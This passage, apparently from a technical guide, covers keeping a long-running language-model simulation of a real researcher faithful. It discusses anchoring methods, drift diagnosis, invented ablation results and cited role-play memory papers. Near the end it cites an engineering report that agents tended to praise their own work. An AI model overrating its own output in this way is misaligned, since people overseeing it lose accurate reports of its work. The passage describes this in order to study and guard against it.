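The curves have a different shape for anchors that add information. Retrieval and consultation can correct answers that were wrong from the start, which raises g and lowers w, so A may rise while C falls. Someone tuning for consistency would then weaken the anchor even though it was working. But re-insertion should not raise A far above its value at step 0. If it does, the packet was badly presented at the start or some held-out answers have leaked into it.

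For steering, the builders vary the coefficient and score the simulation's verdicts rather than its tone. For an ensemble, they vary the number of runs in each vote and measure C as the agreement between two separate votes. In every case they should also give the simulation some research tasks with known answers, since a strong anchor can make a model worse at such tasks. A setting that raises A by 0.02 but reduces the number of correct results on those tasks by a tenth is probably not worth using.

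## Using the anchors together and diagnosing a run

To continue the invented example, suppose the builders of the simulated researcher have chosen a strength for each anchor and now want the simulation to judge 20 research plans over 100 steps, one every five steps.

### One plan from start to finish

Before starting any runs, the builders remove the held-out documents from the corpus and write the 3,000-token core packet, which the original corrects. They also put the held-out questions to a fresh simulation and to the bare model. Then they start three separate runs, each with the packet's verdicts in a different order. They give all three the same 20 plans so they can compare verdicts without merging the runs' work.

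At every step, the program retrieves up to five passages. When the run's task is to judge a plan, the program uses the plan's summary as the query. Every ten steps, it re-inserts the packet, followed by the run's main findings.

Suppose that by step 40 each run has judged eight plans, and the runs split two to one on four of them. The original judges those four, two of the other four picked at random, and two questions that the corpus doesn't settle. The builders then correct the runs or go back to a saved state. They consult the original again at step 80, and the original reviews the finished work. This procedure leaves out steering, which has little evidence behind it for individual people.

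| Item | Tokens processed (millions) |
|---|---|
| Three runs of 100 steps, with the packet at the top | 15.75 |
| Retrieved passages at every step | 0.60 |
| Re-insertion every ten steps, keeping the latest copy | 0.81 |
| Rerunning steps 61 to 80 of one run after a correction | 1.45 |
| 112 held-out questions at steps 0, 50 and 100 of one run | 17.81 |
| Total | 36.42 |

The tests take nearly half the tokens. Once a few pilot runs have shown how the simulation drifts, builders can skip the tests in routine runs. Without the tests, the total is 18.6 million tokens, about 3.5 times what one run without anchors processes. Most of the increase comes from the two additional runs.

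The person being simulated spends about seven and a half hours on preparation: two hours on an interview, ten minutes correcting the packet, nearly four hours answering the 112 questions, and most of the rest answering 50 of them again to estimate the retest ceiling. Each set of three runs then takes another two hours of their time, in three 40-minute sessions.

At five minutes per plan, the original could judge all 20 in an hour and 40 minutes, which is less time than the consultations take. A simulation that produced only verdicts would therefore take more of the original's time than it saved, so it is worth running only if the reading, notes and written objections behind the verdicts are also useful.

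### Systems that combine several measures

Nobody seems to have published a test of such a plan on a real person. The closest systems play fictional characters. *FictionRAG* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate memories for events, the character's traits and the rules of the fictional world. Before the model replies, a correction loop checks the retrieved material for faults, such as signs of persona drift or conflicting world rules, and corrects them. The paper reports significantly better factual accuracy, persona stability and consistency with the fictional world than existing systems achieved on a dataset of twenty classic novels.

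The events in a finished novel are fixed, so the loop can check against them. A similar loop over a researcher's corpus could catch an outdated passage, but it couldn't supply an opinion the researcher has never formed.

In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what each part of a combined system contributes. Their system stores first-person summaries of the scenes a character took part in, facts labelled with the characters who could know them, and examples of how the character behaves in different situations. They asked characters from eight novels 4,386 multiple-choice questions. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of these and should have declined to answer the rest. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean of the scores on these two sets of questions, so it is low if either score is low.

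| Version | Right answers to answerable questions (%) | Correct refusals (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Without scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| Without facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
| Facts without the labels | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Facts with random labels | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| Best earlier system | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |

The same kind of label determines both which facts the system may use and which questions it should refuse, so part of its lead over earlier systems is built into the test. The comparisons between its own versions are more informative. Removing the scene summaries improved the answers but made the characters claim knowledge they shouldn't have. A test with only answerable questions would have shown only the improvement.

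Better searching alone did not solve this problem. *ComoRAG* (2025), which searches in repeated cycles, raised accuracy on one test about long stories from 64.6 to 72.9 per cent. But in the test by Tang and colleagues, its combined score was 37.7, compared with 37.2 for a plain character description with no search. Tang and colleagues intend their own system only for virtual characters and discourage using it to simulate real, identifiable people.

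### Continuing a run or starting again

Instead of anchoring a long run, builders can end it early, write a short hand-over note and start again from the clean packet. This takes much less computing because the context stays short. A single run of 100 steps processes 5.25 million tokens. Two runs of 50 steps with a 2,000-token note between them process 2.85 million, and four runs of 25 steps with the same size of note between runs process 1.65 million.

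Continuing the session keeps the details of the work but also all the text that has pulled the simulation away from the person. Restarting clears that text, but a 2,000-token note then has to replace 50,000 tokens of work. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bookmarks*, argue that repeated summarising in role-play inevitably discards important details, and their system instead searches for what the current task needs. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) adds that memory systems for role-play tend to keep the salient facts and neglect how the character interprets them. For example, a note might record that an experiment failed but not that the researcher being simulated would have found the failure encouraging.

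Restarting a simulation helps most when drift builds up slowly. The simulated students drifted fastest in the first few turns, so each restart would return them to the steepest part of the decline. In the coding sessions, the shift was already there at the earliest test, so a fresh run might soon shift as far.

The model also matters. In an engineering post on long coding tasks, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as its context filled. Compaction didn't fix this well enough, but restarting with a structured note did. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the engineer dropped the restarts and ran a single session with compaction. The post is about finishing software, not staying in character, but it gives builders a reason to repeat the comparison whenever they change models.

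In *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a persona through 183 rounds of conversation, periodically clearing the context and switching to a different model, which had to continue from searchable records of knowledge and past dialogue. Several large general-purpose models kept the persona's tone and earlier topics. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much worse, and a model specialised for role-play became theatrical and often left out required parts of its replies. In a separate small test, turning off the search of past dialogue cut accuracy from 100 to 66.7 per cent. A restarted simulation should therefore be able to search the old run's full record as well as read the note. The main experiment had no parallel conversation with an intact context, so it can't show whether clearing the context helped or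 harmed the persona.

#### How errors survive in the note

Suppose the run has drifted by step 45 and approves plan 9, which the original would reject. At step 50 it writes in the note, "Plan 9's method is sound, so later plans can rely on it." The new run starts with a clean packet and no drift, but it hasn't read the evidence on plan 9, so it accepts the note's claim and approves plan 12 because that plan uses the same method.

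The held-out questions wouldn't reveal this because none of them concerns plan 9. A could return to 0.62 while the simulation's work still depended on the drifted verdict.

Builders can limit the damage by restricting the note to open questions and findings with their sources. Fresh copies, each given only the packet and one plan, can then rejudge the ten earlier plans, which takes about 130,000 tokens. Any verdict that changes becomes a question for the original. Anthropic's post supports using separate copies. It reports that agents tended to praise their own work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of itself. The same engineer kept the initial plan for each program general, for fear that a wrong technical detail would cause errors in everything built on it.

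Omissions are harder to catch because a drifted run may leave out the one result the original would have cared about, and judging the listed plans again won't reveal it. The builders can check the program's log, instead of asking the model, to see which papers it read, and then have a fresh copy look through the abstracts for anything the note missed.

### Anchors that interfere with each other

In a combined plan, the search queries that drifted runs write can also prevent consultations with the original. If all three runs have drifted towards approving staged tests, they may all search for the benefits of such tests, find the same few concessions and approve a plan unanimously. The original then sees the plan only if it is picked at random.

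Shared corrections cause a similar problem. Suppose the builders give all three runs the original's objection to the deception-labelling plan, which is that nobody has checked whether people can do the labelling. Later, all three reject a plan to pay people to mark spelling mistakes, even though people recognise those easily. The runs agree only because each has applied the same answer too broadly. If shared answers raise the correlation between the runs' errors from 0.4 to 0.7, the three runs become equivalent to 1.25 independent ones instead of 1.7.

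When no later work depends on an answer, the builders can give it to only two of the three runs, leaving out a different run each time. If those two reject a related plan that the third approves, the builders know that the answer caused the rejections and can check whether the reason behind it applies to that plan. When later work does depend on the answer, every run needs it, and the builders should count the three runs as a single vote on related plans.

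If the program stores notes from the run alongside the original's writings, searches can also return the run's own writing. A search at step 70 may return a draft from step 50, written in the original's voice, as though it were the original's work. Zhao and colleagues keep knowledge and dialogue in separate stores partly because an older text that looks closer to the query can outrank a newer correction. The stores also need different time weights. By default, their formula cuts a passage's score by a factor of *e* for every 168 hours of age, and again for every 20 rounds. After 30 days, age alone would leave 1.4 per cent of the score. That may suit remarks made in conversation, but it would keep almost everything a researcher had ever written out of the search results.

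A steering vector can work against the packet because it carries no dates. A vector averaged over ten years of referee reports includes opinions the original has since abandoned, whereas the packet states the current ones. Builders can check for this by testing the two measures separately and together. Suppose A at step 100 is 0.50 with neither, 0.58 with re-insertion, 0.53 with steering and 0.56 with both. The interaction is

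0.56 − 0.58 − 0.53 + 0.50 = −0.05

so steering helps by 0.03 on its own but costs 0.02 when the builders are already re-inserting the packet.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right voice, wrong judgment | The material conveys style but few decisions, or the model quotes passages without using them | Ask held-out questions with every option in neutral prose, then swap in passages by a researcher with opposite views | Add dated verdicts with reasons, especially rejections. Don't rely on fine-tuning, which mainly improves the voice |
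| Stable answers that all match the generic view | The model fills gaps with what is typical of the field | Compare the answers with the bare model's and with those of close colleagues | Add material on where the original differs from the field, and consult the original. More runs won't help |
| Old opinions on new questions | An old verdict in the packet or a retrieved passage outweighs newer evidence | Fork the run, remove the old verdict and ask again | Link old opinions to current ones, and place new findings after the packet |
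| Sound early, poor late | Drift, or an early mistake that later steps depend on | Give a fresh copy the same plan and evidence, then question saved states | Re-insert more often or restart if the cause is drift. If it is a mistake, go back to before it |
| Sudden change after a restart | The note contains an error or omits something | Ask the same question in the last state before the restart | Judge the earlier plans again from their sources |

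Several symptoms can have more than one cause, and the quickest way to tell the causes apart is to trace one wrong verdict back to its source. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) divides faithful role-play into four abilities that can fail separately: retaining knowledge of the persona, recalling the relevant part, staying within its limits, and producing a reply that fits it.

Suppose the simulation approves a plan at step 90 that the real person rejects. The builders first look for the person's objection in the corpus. If it isn't there, the simulation should have said that the corpus didn't settle the question. If it is there but the search missed it, the query or the ranking is at fault. If the search did return it, the builders fork the run, put that one passage directly before the question and ask again. If the verdict changes, the other text in the context was keeping the model from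 using the passage. If it doesn't, the model isn't acting on the passage even when it is directly before the question, and inserting it again will probably do little. Leins and colleagues suggest that this failure may explain why naming the faulty behaviour worked better in their experiment than repeating the whole persona.

### Removing one anchor at a time

A combined plan may work well even if some of its parts contribute nothing. The engineer in Anthropic's post first simplified a coding system by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time.

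The builders of the simulated researcher can do the same. In the invented results below, the simulation answers 200 held-out questions at step 100, and the corpus has relevant passages for 120 of them. C is the agreement between these answers and the first ones the simulation gave from the packet alone.

| Removed | Matches, corpus relevant (of 120) | Matches, corpus silent (of 80) | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
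| Nothing | 95 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Re-insertion | 92 | 42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Retrieval | 77 | 47 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Consultation | 93 | 37 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| The two extra runs | 94 | 44 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| All four | 60 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Retrieval improves fidelity the most, but only on questions the corpus covers, while consultation helps mainly on the others. The two extra runs add 0.01 and use more than 11 million tokens, so they are the obvious part to cut. However, retrieval would look harmful if judged by C.

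The four separate losses add up to 0.17, but removing all four anchors together lowers A by 0.20. The anchors partly substitute for one another, because retrieved passages also indicate whom the model is simulating. Suppose removing both re-insertion and retrieval lowers A to 0.54. That loss of 0.16 is larger than the 0.11 total from removing them separately, so re-insertion matters more than its own row shows. Builders should therefore also test removing pairs of anchors that might serve the same purpose.

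Most of these differences are too small to trust. If 22 per cent of the answers switch between matching and not matching, the standard error of each difference is about 0.033. Retrieval's loss of 0.08 is well above that, but consultation's 0.05 is doubtful, and confirming re-insertion's 0.03 would take about 1,900 questions.

Removing an anchor can also change how much the other anchors contribute. Without re-insertion, the runs may disagree more often and send the original person more questions, and the extra answers would hide part of the loss from removing re-insertion. Leins and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because a successful correction made further corrections less likely. They recommend giving every version the same number of interventions, which here means eight questions per consultation. Every version judges the same 20 plans, so the original person needs to judge each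 plan only once, and the builders can reuse the answers.
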